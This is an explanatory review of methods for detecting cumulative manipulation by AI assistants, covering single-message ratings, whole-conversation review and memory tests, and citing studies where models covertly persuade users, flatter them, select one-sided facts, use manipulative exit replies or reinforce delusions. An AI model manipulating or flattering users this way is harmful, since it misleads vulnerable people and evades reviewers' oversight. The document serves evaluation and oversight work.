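Shen and colleagues' PUPPET dataset comes from their hidden-incentive experiment with GPT-4o. Each participant rated a statement related to their question from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), both before and after the conversation. For instance, people who asked whether to start investing rated the statement that investing more money is generally beneficial, even at high risk. The researchers randomly assigned participants to six conditions. Four had a harmful or prosocial incentive, with or without a profile of the participant, and the other two were controls with no hidden incentive.

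Ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points, counting movement in both directions, although the median change was near zero. A harmful incentive roughly doubled the odds that someone would shift towards the harmful belief. In a repeat with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 new participants, the average movement was 15.8 points.

Shen and colleagues then had GPT-4o score all 1,035 transcripts, using prompts from earlier research on detecting manipulation and unethical persuasion. Of the nine scores, only a 1–5 rating of overall persuasiveness correlated with the size of the belief shift. The correlation was 0.137, which corresponds to about 2% of the variation between people. The other eight scores, including one from a detector based on *MentalManip*, had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04.

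Language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict the shift itself. Four models received the transcript, the statement and the person's starting rating, and their predictions correlated with the actual change at 0.38 to 0.46. GPT-4o did best, but it missed by 14 points on average. Its root-mean-square error, which penalizes large misses more heavily, was 20 points, compared with about 22 for predicting the average change for everybody. Adding the participant's profile made no consistent difference.

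The starting rating probably explains some of the models' advantage over the detectors, because someone who starts at 95 can't go much higher. The models were also predicting the direction of the change, while the main test of the detectors used only its size. It would help to know how well the starting rating alone predicts the shift.

The result applies to human message raters only by inference, because the detectors were automated and read complete transcripts of single conversations. Someone who rates one message at a time sees less, and so is unlikely to do much better, though an attentive person might notice things that GPT-4o misses.

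*CogManip* reports a far closer link, a correlation of −0.89 between its total manipulation score and an index of how well users resisted. However, GPT-4o was both the user and the judge. The correlation also came from 65 averages, one for each of 13 models in each of five kinds of scenario, and averaging removes most of the variation between conversations. The PUPPET result is the better guide to what happens with real people.

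### Propensity and efficacy

Akbulut and colleagues measured how often a model used manipulative cues (its propensity) and how much it changed people (its efficacy). Their nine experiments, with 10,101 participants, covered public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their initial view from 0 to 100, then either chatted with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns or read one-sided information cards. In both chat conditions, the model had a covert goal of promoting one option. The researchers also instructed it to use particular manipulative cues in one condition, and not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation in the other.

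Propensity was the share of the model's replies in which the LLM judge found at least one of the eight cues. For efficacy, the researchers recorded whether people strengthened or reversed their belief in the intended direction, and whether they then acted on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The researchers compared both chat groups with the people who had read the cards.

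The researchers measured propensity, the share of replies containing a manipulative cue, only in the policy experiments. It was 30.3% when the model was instructed to manipulate and 8.8% when it was not. Both chat groups changed significantly more than the card readers on three of the four outcomes. The chat groups did not differ significantly from each other, even though manipulative replies were more than three times as common in the group whose model was instructed to manipulate.

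In other domains, instructions to manipulate did lead more people to strengthen their beliefs about finance and more to reverse their beliefs about health. Nobody counted cues in those two domains, so it isn't clear whether the cues were responsible.

Several things could explain why propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. The efficacy measure counts every change of mind, including changes caused by ordinary arguments. The model argued for one side in both chat conditions, so its arguments may have caused most of the changes. Some cues may also have made participants harder to persuade. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour, whereas disparaging other people and casting doubt on the participant's surroundings were associated with more change in belief. A single cue rate combines these cues as if they all had effects in the same direction.

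Even those patterns are hard to interpret. A model might appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting, in which case the resistance caused the appeal. Akbulut and colleagues also didn't correct for testing many cues at once, and the judge's mistakes on borderline replies would hide some real associations. The study shows that a reviewer can't use a count of manipulative tactics as a substitute for measuring what happened to users, but it doesn't show that the tactics are harmless or ineffective. Results from one population may also be a poor guide to another, since 22 of 24 comparisons between India and one of the other two countries found significantly different outcomes.

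### Accurate replies that shift opinion

Some replies shift opinion without containing any tactic that a rater could mark. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) asked 1,912 Americans to read summaries of two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. Some participants read text from Wikipedia. Others read summaries that GPT-4o wrote either with no political instructions or with a deliberately liberal or conservative framing. All the summaries were factually accurate.

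Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Readers of GPT-4o's default summaries averaged 3.57, compared with 3.47 for Wikipedia readers, a small effect of 0.14 standard deviations. Readers of the deliberately liberal summaries averaged 3.67, and readers of the conservative ones averaged 3.36.

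The default effect was statistically significant overall but not among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately. The study also measured opinions only once, right after reading, and tested only two events. Wikipedia is not a neutral baseline, so the difference shows that the two sources lead readers to somewhat different opinions but not which source is slanted. In AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias*, senior author Daniel Karell suggests that the modest effects "could compound" in people who often ask chatbots for facts.

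A tenth of a point on this scale equals 2.5 points on a 0–100 scale. If a weekly summary moved a reader that much each time, and half of each shift faded within a month, the total shift would level off at about 16 points, by a rough calculation. This assumes that the twentieth summary moves a reader as much as the first, which nobody has tested and which may well be false.

### Why a rater can miss the influence

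Raters who judge single messages can miss cumulative manipulation because each message shows too little of it for them to flag, because the fault is something the message leaves out, or because the message's meaning depends on earlier turns. Each problem needs a different remedy, and adding more raters helps little with any of them.

Suppose raters score how strongly each reply urges the lonely man to stay and talk, on a scale from 1 to 7, and flag anything at 5 or above. Over two months, his assistant's average score rises from 2 to 3. Nearly every reply still scores below 5, and showing the raters more of the conversation might not change any score. Reviewers could detect the rise if they kept the scores instead of only the flags. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about one point, the average of 50 replies has a standard error of 0.14, so a one-point rise is easy to detect.

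Raters need outside material to detect omissions, as in the flu shot example, because the message itself contains nothing wrong. With that material, people can label omissions quite consistently. In *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026), which covers selective and misleading use of information in conversations, two human raters reached a kappa of 0.78 when they had the full packet of evidence for each case. Because they had more than the conversation clip, the figure is only weak evidence about ordinary message rating. Someone also has to assemble the packet, which could easily take longer than the rating.

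When a message's meaning depends on earlier turns, raters need to see those particular turns. "You always feel better after we talk" is harmless unless the user has just said he is thinking of phoning his sister. The three preceding messages would be enough to reveal that, but not if the assistant were using something he confided in session three to discourage him in session seventeen. A rater who doesn't know what the system has stored from earlier sessions would take the reply for a lucky guess or a kindness.

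### What single-message ratings do well

Message ratings work best when the manipulation is overt and the codebook describes it exactly. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* counted manipulative replies to users who were trying to leave, such as replies suggesting that they were going too soon. These made up an average of 37.4% of replies across five apps, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, and a sixth app, Flourish, produced none. At half a minute per reply, two raters could each label 200 replies from each of the five apps in about 17 hours of combined work. A developer would learn from the labels which app has the problem and which tactic to remove.

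Other overt features are also easy to label. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared a human rater with a language model and found agreement of 0.94 on explicit calls to action, but only 0.58 on appeals to morals and values.

A manipulative message is worth catching even when it fails. Akbulut and colleagues argue that trying to bypass someone's reasoning wrongs that person whether or not they change their mind. Before a model is released, its behaviour may also be the only thing a reviewer can measure.

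Counting labels over time recovers some of the information lost when reviewers judge each reply separately. The lonely man's assistant went from 5 invitations in its first 50 replies to 11 in its last 50, but chance alone would produce a difference that large at least one time in ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 22% at the usual 5% significance level, a reviewer needs about 140 replies from each period. If the raters catch only 80% of invitations and wrongly flag 5% of other replies, the apparent rise shrinks from 12 to 9 percentage points, and the reviewer needs about 270 from each period.

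The man has only 50 replies in each period, so the reviewer would have to pool replies from many users. That works if the assistant drifts with every user. If it drifts with only 2% of them, like the model that Williams and colleagues trained, the pooled rate rises from 10% to 10.24%, and detecting that would take roughly 250,000 replies from each period. Counting separately for users who seem isolated or who use the assistant heavily is far more practical, provided the reviewer has chosen those groups in advance. The codebook and the judge also have to stay the same, since a judge that became stricter in March would produce a trend even if the assistant had not changed.

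## Reviewing a whole conversation

A whole conversation shows a reviewer the order of the messages, what the user said in between, and any correction the assistant made later. Reading it from start to finish isn't enough, because a reviewer can easily miss small changes across sixty exchanges, or imagine them after becoming suspicious. The reviewer needs to settle on a procedure before reading.

Suppose the assistant and the user from the earlier example, who was worried about the flu shot, each send sixty messages. A review could go as follows.

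1. Choose conversations by length and topic as well as by automatic flags.
2. Mark the user's stated position at fixed points, such as every tenth exchange.
3. Code each message with the preceding messages in view.
4. Plot the codes and the user's position over time.
5. Record when each pattern first appears and whether the assistant ever corrects it.
6. Have a second reviewer judge the same conversation blind.
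7. Ask the key questions again in a fresh conversation and compare the answers.

### Choosing conversations and getting the full record

Automatic flags usually respond to single messages, so a reviewer who reads only flagged conversations will mostly find overt problems. The review sample should also include long conversations and conversations on topics where a slant could do damage, such as health, money and close relationships. A few ordinary conversations of similar length and topic are useful for comparison.

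Random sampling tends to miss long conversations because they are rare. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Jared Moore and colleagues studied the logs of 19 people who reported that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages, but the longest had 5,067. A reviewer who picks a conversation at random has a 1 in 4,761 chance of drawing the longest one. Picking a random message and then reading the conversation around it makes drawing the longest one about 62 times as likely.

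The transcript may also be less complete than it looks. ChatGPT exports a conversation as a tree, which gains a branch whenever the user regenerates a reply or edits an earlier message. Moore and colleagues followed one branch and left out hidden messages, which users can't see but which can influence the replies. That makes sense for describing what people read, but a reviewer looking for manipulation should keep the other branches and the hidden messages if possible. The other branches can show, for example, that a user regenerated a reply four times until the assistant agreed with her, and so partly steered the conversation herself.

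### Marking what the user says she believes

At every tenth exchange, the reviewer copies the user's latest statement on the question and rates it on a short scale, say from −2 (she will certainly skip the flu shot) to 2 (she will certainly have it). If she has said nothing about it in those ten exchanges, the reviewer writes "not stated" instead of guessing. The interval is fixed because reviewers who choose the points themselves will tend to pick the most dramatic quotations. Rating the user's statements before coding the assistant's replies also helps keep the reviewer's opinion of the assistant from affecting the ratings.

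These marks record only what she said. Morrin and colleagues warn against reading mental states from transcripts. They point out that the psychiatric patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least, while others sound completely detached from reality and pose no risk to themselves or anyone else. Reviewers working with volunteers can ask them directly. Morrin and colleagues suggest asking after each short conversation how certain people feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to continue. They also suggest following up on sleep and behaviour. Reviewers working from stored logs can't do any of this, so they should write "she said she would skip the shot" rather than "she became convinced".

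### Coding each message in context

Moore and colleagues began with 53 codes and reduced them to 28. Over several rounds, they labelled messages themselves, compared their labels with a language model's, and rewrote definitions where the two disagreed. The codes cover behaviour by the user, such as expressing isolation, and by the chatbot, such as claiming a unique connection with the user.

A version of Google's Gemini 3 coded the full set. For each code, the model read a target message and the three messages before it, quoted the words that supported its decision, and scored how well the target message fit the code from 0 to 10. The cutoff for a match was 7 for most codes and 9 for some, including those about self-harm and violence.

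As a check, the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves, with three people judging each. Agreement among the people was 0.613, and agreement between the model and the human majority was 0.566. These are averages, and agreement varied widely between codes. The table shows six of the codes, each based on only 20 messages.

| Code | Agreement among people | Model with human majority |
|---|---|---|
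| User expresses isolation | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Chatbot implies it is sentient | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Chatbot claims a unique connection | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance to the user or the chat | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot expresses friendship or partnership | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Explicit statements were fairly easy to code, but people agreed much less on friendliness and flattery, which are probably the cues that matter most in cases like the lonely man's. They agreed slightly less often than chance would predict on whether the chatbot had dismissed counterevidence, so a reviewer who wants to know whether an assistant resisted correction shouldn't rely on one person's label.

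The model also reported too many matches. In 280 random messages it reported 49, of which the human majority accepted 19. People found 6 others that the model had missed, which brought their total to 25, about half the model's count. This casts doubt on some of the study's headline rates. For instance, the model found that chatbots ascribed grand significance in 37.5% of their messages, but in the check people accepted only 4 of its 13 matches for that code.

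For the most sensitive codes, two of the researchers read every message the model had flagged. They kept 69 of 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts and 82 of 133 flagged for violent thoughts. Other reviewers could work the same way, with an LLM judge flagging messages and people deciding which flags are correct. Moore and colleagues recommend their tool only for broad statistics or for filtering messages before people annotate them.

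### From separate codes to a path

A coder who sees three preceding messages still has a narrow view, and even perfect codes would not be a judgement of the whole conversation. Morrin and colleagues argue that evaluators should judge the whole dialogue and report the path it took. They compare looking only at risky end points to aiming an alcohol programme only at people who are visibly jaundiced. They cite research in which relational behaviour by chatbots, such as expressing empathy and talking about a relationship with the user, usually first appeared after the second turn and then snowballed. A grade for the last reply wouldn't show when that behaviour began or what set it off.

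Some tests already track how a model's replies change during a conversation. Psychosis-bench, which one of Morrin's co-authors helped to create, uses scenarios of 12 turns. An LLM judge scores whether each reply brings the user back to reality (0), perpetuates a delusion (1) or amplifies it (2), and uses a similar scale for enabling harm. The test also counts offers of help. According to Morrin and colleagues, the better models start with low scores and keep them low as the conversation becomes more delusional, and they offer help earlier and continue to offer it.

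SIM-VAIL, an automated audit by Veith Weilnhammer and colleagues, tests chatbots in conversations of up to ten turns. Its simulated users combine one of five psychiatric vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, with one of six intentions, such as seeking validation for a belief. The project's slides, *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, report 810 conversations between these 30 kinds of user and nine chatbots, with more than 90,000 ratings of individual turns. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) reports that risk was common and typically accumulated over several turns. Much of it came from replies that looked supportive, such as reassurance that reinforced a simulated user's vulnerability. The University of Oxford announced a public explorer for these conversations, which new reviewers could use to practise following risk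 from turn to turn.

OpenAI ran a longer, 40-turn test on suicide and self-harm. According to Morrin and colleagues, its graph showed that the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation lengthened, while the October version stayed more stable. Anthropic published multi-turn results on the same subject in December 2025, but only as overall rates, so readers can't tell whether the failures came early or late. Even 40 turns is short compared with the conversations that worry clinicians. Morrin and colleagues want developers to occasionally run much longer dialogues and use them to calibrate the short tests.

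For the flu shot conversation, the reviewer could split the sixty replies into six blocks of ten and plot, for each block, how many replies mention a risk of vaccination, how many mention a benefit, and where the user says she stands. Suppose the replies mentioning a risk rise from 3 in the first block to 7 in the last, while her position falls from 0 to −2. The assistant was probably following her if her position fell before the mentions of risk rose, and may have been leading her if it fell afterward. An assistant that only follows can still do harm, as Chandra and colleagues' simulated bot did without having any view of its own. But chance alone would produce a gap this large nearly one time in five, so the plot mainly helps the reviewer decide where to look.

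The reviewer also notes the first reply in which each pattern appears. Across many conversations, this gives the typical number of turns before a problem starts. Morrin and colleagues borrow this approach from studies that measure the time until an event. A conversation that ends after 15 turns without a problem is recorded as "more than 15", because dropping such conversations would make problems seem to start sooner than they do.

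For each correction, reviewers can record what the assistant said, whether it addressed the pattern or just one claim, and how many replies passed before the pattern returned. This is more useful than recording only whether a correction occurred. In SIM-VAIL, early intervention reduced concerning behaviour over the next five turns, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*. Abrupt refusals deserve their own category. Morrin and colleagues note that patients tend to do worse when a therapist or circumstances end psychotherapy too early. They suspect that a chatbot that suddenly stops engaging may also cause harm, though this is an argument by analogy.

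### What the logs of harmed users cannot show

A reviewer looking at a sequence of codes may be tempted to claim that one thing caused the next. Moore and colleagues found that after either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot implied that it was sentient, the conversation continued more than 50% longer.

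These figures come from a regression that predicts how many messages remain, given whether the current message carries a code and what fraction of the conversation has passed. At the halfway point, 50 messages remain in a conversation of 100, and 200 remain in one of 400. Once the fraction is held constant, the number remaining therefore mostly reflects the conversation's length, and the result shows little more than that romantic messages are more common in long conversations. Romance may keep people talking, or long conversations may give romance time to develop, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. An experiment that randomly varied how the chatbot responded to affection could distinguish between these explanations.

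They also found that chatbots were 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest within three messages of the user doing so as they were on average across all the logs. Some of those logs contain hardly any romance, so differences between users account for part of the gap. A reviewer would do better to compare such moments with the rest of the same conversation.

The study also drew only on people who came forward because they felt harmed, many of them through a support group, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no signs of delusion. It had no comparison group of unharmed heavy users. The study therefore can't show how common these spirals are, whether chatbots caused them, or which codes distinguish a harmful conversation from a harmless one. It found sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, but the same models may have flattered other users about as much.

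One participant also supplied 31% of all the messages, and two supplied nearly half. The researchers averaged many of the rates across participants to account for this, but that leaves only 19 data points. They say their codes describe these conversations and can't classify others. The study is still valuable because it shows what real conversations of a thousand messages or more look like, which simulations of ten or twenty turns can't do.

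### How many rounds it takes to detect one-sided selection

When a chatbot misleads by selecting true facts, no single message looks suspicious, but a reviewer can count how many of the facts support each side. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, a fully sycophantic bot limited to true facts gave facts supporting the false claim in 64% of the rounds in which the user voiced that claim, compared with 40% for an impartial bot.

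A single message is weak evidence that a bot is sycophantic. The sycophantic bot is only 1.6 times as likely as the impartial one to present a fact favouring the false claim (0.64 / 0.40). After seeing one such fact, a reviewer who initially thought there was a 10% chance that the bot was sycophantic should raise that estimate to 15%.

Suppose the reviewer accepts a 5% risk of accusing an impartial bot and wants an 80% chance of catching a sycophantic one. The number of rounds needed is approximately

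n = ((1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²

Here p₀ is the expected rate, 0.40, and p₁ is the rate to detect, 0.64. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection. The result is 25.4, so the reviewer needs about 26 rounds. The reviewer flags the bot if at least 15 of the 26 facts favour the false claim. An exact calculation gives this rule a 5.2% false alarm rate and an 81% chance of catching a sycophantic bot.

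The table gives the same calculation for other lengths. *CogManip* uses 4 turns, SIM-VAIL up to 10, Psychosis-bench 12 and OpenAI's test 40. These tests weren't designed to catch one-sided selection, but the figures show how little a short conversation can reveal about it.

| Rounds | Flag if at least this many favour the false claim | False alarms | Sycophantic bots caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3% | 17% |
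| 10 | 7 | 5% | 49% |
| 12 | 8 | 6% | 55% |
| 26 | 15 | 5% | 81% |
| 40 | 22 | 4% | 91% |

The calculation depends on knowing the expected rate. If the evidence on a topic is evenly split, an impartial bot will report a fact for each side half the time, and the rule of 15 in 26 will wrongly flag it 28% of the time. The reviewer could estimate the rate by having a neutral user raise the same topic in another conversation, but both rates would then be uncertain, so the reviewer would need about 53 rounds from each conversation.

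Real cases will often need more rounds. A bot that is sycophantic in only half of the rounds would favour the false claim 52% of the time, and detecting that takes about 105 rounds. The reviewer should count only rounds in which the user has just stated the false claim, because the 64% figure applies only to those. Rounds in a real conversation also depend on one another. An assistant that has mentioned one allergic reaction may well mention it again, so the reviewer should count a repeated fact once.

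Most conversations are too short for this test. The median conversation in Moore and colleagues' logs has 14 messages, or about seven rounds, so a reviewer would usually have to link several conversations from the same person.

### A second reader who does not know the answer

The second reviewer should not know the first reviewer's codes, what later happened to the user, or which version of the model was talking. Removing the labels may not be enough, as Liu, Zheng and colleagues show in a small experiment, *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*. Nine simulated users each had three conversations of 12 turns. The researchers periodically brought the chatbot back to what was known in one conversation, framed it once as safety-minded in another, and did nothing in the third.

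Before LLM judges scored the 27 conversations, the researchers removed the intervention prompts, the system messages and the model's reasoning. A classifier could still identify the condition from the remaining text 55.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. A human reader might notice the same differences in style, so it makes sense to ask the second reviewer, after the verdict, to guess which version produced the conversation, and to report how often such guesses are right.

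Liu and colleagues scored each conversation from −1 to 4 for how far the chatbot endorsed unsupported beliefs. Periodic grounding lowered the average score by 0.55 points compared with doing nothing, but they detected no difference between periodic grounding and the one-time framing. With nine simulated users, they could easily have missed a modest difference.

To reach an overall verdict, reviewers could follow the steps that *CogManip* sets for its LLM judge. The judge lists the strategies used in each turn, then quotes the evidence, and only then scores the whole dialogue on all 15 strategies. Anyone who disputes a score can trace it back to particular sentences. But *CogManip* also instructs the judge "Do not give 0 lightly" and requires a dialogue score above zero for any strategy listed in even one turn. A lapse that the assistant corrects two turns later would still count against it,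 so these rules are better suited to finding possible manipulation than to reaching a fair verdict.

Fourteen people checked 1,680 of the dialogues, with two scoring each one. Some annotators' total scores ran from 0 to 120, while the LLM judge's mostly fell between 20 and 40. After the researchers put every annotator's scores on a common scale, the correlation between the human scores and the judge's was 0.459. *CogManip* presents this as strong support for the judge. It may be good enough for comparing models over a thousand dialogues, but the human and automated scores shared only about a fifth of their variation, which is too little for a decision about one conversation. Because annotators scored so differently, a fixed limit, such as a total of 30, would also be strict for one reviewer and lenient for another.

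None of this settles whether people find manipulation more reliably by judging the whole dialogue or by rating its turns. In a small comparison, Shen and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other more on whole conversations than on single messages, but they could agree and still be wrong. For a better test, researchers could plant a known pattern in some conversations, such as fewer and fewer suggestions to ring a friend. They would randomly assign reviewers to rate shuffled turns, turns in order or the whole conversation, then count how many planted patterns each group found and how many it reported where there were none.

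### Asking the same question again

The last step is to find out what the assistant would have said without the preceding conversation. The reviewer picks questions whose answers mattered, such as "Should I get the flu shot this year?", and asks them in a fresh conversation with memory switched off. A model's answers can vary from one attempt to the next, so asking once proves little. Suppose the reviewer asks the flu shot question 20 times in fresh conversations and 20 times as a continuation of the original conversation. If the assistant recommends the shot 18 times without the history and 9 times with it, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

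That difference may still be justified. If the user said in exchange 12 that she was allergic to an ingredient of the vaccine, the answer should change. The reviewer can check by adding a third version, a fresh conversation that opens with a neutral list of the relevant facts. If the list alone brings the recommendations down to about 9 in 20, the history changed the answer for a good reason. If they stay near 18, something else in the conversation had an effect, such as the user's insistence or the assistant's own earlier replies.

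Two studies give good reason to expect models to behave differently over many turns than in one. Moore and colleagues cite an experiment by Geng and colleagues in which models responded differently to a moral dilemma after ten rounds of discussion. Morrin and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 200,000 simulated conversations in which models performed worse over several turns than in one.

In *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, Chia, Wong and Pan (2026) altered the internal activations of three small open models to make them respond badly to people in distress. They then tested the altered and original models on about 2,000 single messages, most from people in a mental health crisis, and on 112 conversations of 20 turns. GPT-4o graded the replies, and the altered models did consistently worse in both formats.

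This shows that single messages can expose a model that behaves badly from the start. It is much weaker evidence about an assistant that goes wrong gradually, because Chia and colleagues built the fault into the model. They also created artificial conversations by splitting a single user message into sentences and using one per turn, and the judge graded each reply separately.

A replay needs the same model version, system prompt and settings as the original conversation, so developers who want to run replays have to keep them. A replay can show how the history changed the assistant's answers, but not whether those answers changed the user.

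### How conversation reviews go wrong

Long conversations can tire reviewers. At 20 seconds a message, the longest one in Moore and colleagues' logs would take about 28 hours to read. A tired reviewer may miss late messages or label them by habit, and either could create a false trend. One safeguard is to code the blocks in random order, with earlier messages available for context. Another is to mix in messages the reviewer has already coded and check whether the new labels match the old ones.

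Hindsight has the opposite effect. Someone who knows that a user ended up in hospital will probably see warnings in early messages that would otherwise seem ordinary. The annotators in Moore and colleagues' study were all co-authors, so they knew that every message came from a person who reported harm. Reviewers can limit this bias by reading in order with the later messages hidden and writing down a verdict at each stopping point. Mixing in conversations that ended well also helps.

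Summaries save time, but they tend to lose the cues reviewers need to detect cumulative manipulation. A summary of the sixty exchanges might read: "The user was worried about side effects. The assistant explained the risks and suggested talking to a doctor." That could be accurate even if the assistant mentioned the doctor once, in its third reply, and the risks 38 times. Reviewers can use a summary to navigate a long transcript, but they have to take the counts from the full text.

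Another problem is that simulated users may not change as people do. A real user might get bored, ask her sister, or return the next day with a different opinion. *CogManip* tells its simulated user to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the assistant targets a weakness, so its measure of resistance partly reflects that instruction. In Chia and colleagues' conversations, nothing the assistant said could alter the user's next sentence. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* lists the use of language models as both users and judges among SIM-VAIL's limitations. Developers could test a simulator by cutting real conversations off after ten exchanges, having the simulator continue them, and checking whether the simulated user's stated position moves about as far as the real user's did.

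## Reviewing one person's history across sessions and personalization

Influence that builds up over several sessions can leave each conversation looking normal. The lonely man's assistant opens every evening with a friendly question, and a reviewer who reads any one conversation sees little change within it. The change appears only when sessions are compared: the assistant's first reply in session seventeen favours his staying at home more than its first reply in session two did. The cause may be one of the assistant's stored notes, which the transcripts don't include. A usage study that examines each transcript separately can't detect this change, however many transcripts it covers.

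### Linking sessions and logging memory

The reviewer starts by asking the man for consent to read his conversations and the stored memory, since the memory may reveal more about him than any one chat. The reviewer then puts the conversations in date order and records which model version answered and whether memory was on. Asking about deleted chats and second accounts also helps, because a missing month could contain the start of the pattern.

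The memory log takes more work. Toner's *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook* lists several ways assistants carry information forward: longer context windows, stored transcripts or summaries of them, facts extracted from conversations, and profiles containing predicted preferences. The log has to cover each of these that the system uses. For each stored item, it should give the exact text, the date, the message it came from, whether the user asked for it to be stored, and any later change. For each reply, it should list the stored items the model received with the question. In the man's case, the log might show that he complained about visits once, in session three, after a long weekend with his sister, and that the model then received the note "finds visits tiring" in all seventeen later sessions.

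Users request few of these notes. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that ChatGPT had created 96% of memory entries without a detectable command from the user, and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found the same for 95.36% of 7,051 memory updates. A reviewer therefore shouldn't assume a user knows what the memory contains.

The reviewer also compares the notes with the conversations, looking for notes that no message supports and replies that claim to remember something the log doesn't contain. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of excessive personalization, counts affirming a nonexistent memory as a separate kind of sycophancy, alongside accepting false facts and going along with exaggerated values. To test the memory system itself, a developer could follow *MemAudit* (2026), which uses synthetic users with known profiles and checks how much of each profile the system recovers.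 The paper lists as a limitation that its results may not carry over to people whose circumstances change rapidly, which is a serious gap here because cumulative manipulation involves a user who is changing.

### Comparing early answers with late ones

Once the history is in order, the reviewer looks for subjects the user raised more than once and pairs early questions with late ones. Someone who can't see the dates or the answers should decide which questions match, because wording affects the reply. "Should I go to Tom's on Saturday?" and "Is it worth dragging myself to the reunion?" are both about seeing other people, but the wording of the second makes a no more likely. Another person then codes the answers without seeing the dates.

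Answers to the same question can differ between sessions because the user supplied new facts, the developer updated the model, or the model's memory of the user changed. To isolate the effect of memory, the reviewer puts the same question to one fixed version of the model and varies only the stored memory.

### Testing what the memory does

In an invented example, the company behind an assistant also sells a sleep course. A woman has asked the assistant about her bad sleep many times over three months, and it seems to recommend the course more and more often. A reviewer takes ten of her questions and asks each one 20 times under each of five conditions, using a fresh conversation each time, which gives 200 replies per condition.

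| What the model receives with the question | Replies recommending the paid course (invented) |
|---|---|
| No memory | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| An instruction to personalize, with an empty memory | 24 of 200 (12%) |
| Another user's memory, of similar length | 22 of 200 (11%) |
| Her full memory | 68 of 200 (34%) |
| Her memory without the note "would pay for a quick fix" | 28 of 200 (14%) |

Her memory raises the rate by 24 percentage points. Neither the instruction nor the mere presence of notes seems to explain the rise. Removing a single note eliminates 20 of the 24 points.

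Because the 200 replies come from only ten questions, the reviewer should calculate the difference for each question and then average the ten. If those differences have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13 to 35 points. Treating every reply as independent would give a range of 16 to 32, which is probably too narrow.

Removing notes one at a time can mislead the reviewer when two notes record similar information. If the memory also contained "bought a premium sleep app in May", deleting either note might change little because the model would still have the other. The reviewer should therefore also remove related notes together and test the suspect note with no other notes in memory.

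To test for a build-up, the reviewer can load the memory as it stood after weeks 2, 6 and 12 and ask the same questions each time. If the share of answers recommending a paid course rose from 12% to 21% to 34%, that would show that the growing memory was strengthening the effect, even if no single session contained a visible turning point. The recommendation could still be appropriate, for instance if the user had asked for a paid course.

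Developers can run these tests far more easily than outsiders. According to Tech Policy Press' *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough*, some assistants offer users at most a switch that turns memory off for all chats. Outside reviewers can write the notes into a system prompt themselves, but the real product may select and present them differently.

### What experiments have found about memory and sycophancy

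Experiments broadly support the suspicion that memory makes assistants more agreeable, though the size of the effect varies a lot between models. The most realistic test is in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025). For two weeks, 38 American students asked a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini their everyday questions, averaging 90 queries each.

The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from Reddit posts by people who other Reddit users thought had behaved badly. The models answered with no context, with a student's whole chat history, or with a memory profile condensed from that history. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the user had done something wrong.

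| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with chat history (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

GPT-4o judged the replies, and it agreed with the majority of three people on 81.5% of a sample of 300. The changes come from a regression that lets the effect differ by gender and politics. As the equation is written, they describe only the 8 of the 38 participants who were neither men nor liberal. However, the researchers found no significant differences between groups.

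Unrelated synthetic conversations of the same length also raised sycophancy, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the effect of chat history may therefore have little to do with the user. The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalize, which Jain and colleagues suspect may matter more than what the model knows about the user. The empty-memory condition in the sleep example checks for this. Jain and colleagues had to build their own profiles because companies don't expose their memory features through the interfaces researchers use.

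Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, compared full conversations with notes from three commercial memory systems. They simulated short exchanges in which a user defended a mistaken view, then asked the model a related question. They measured how often a model that had answered correctly without context switched to the user's wrong answer. On moral dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched 1.6% of the time with the full conversation and 40.2% of the time with notes from a system called Mem0. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 5.7% to 41.2%. The effect was much smaller on science and medical questions, where GPT-5.2's rate never exceeded 3.7%.

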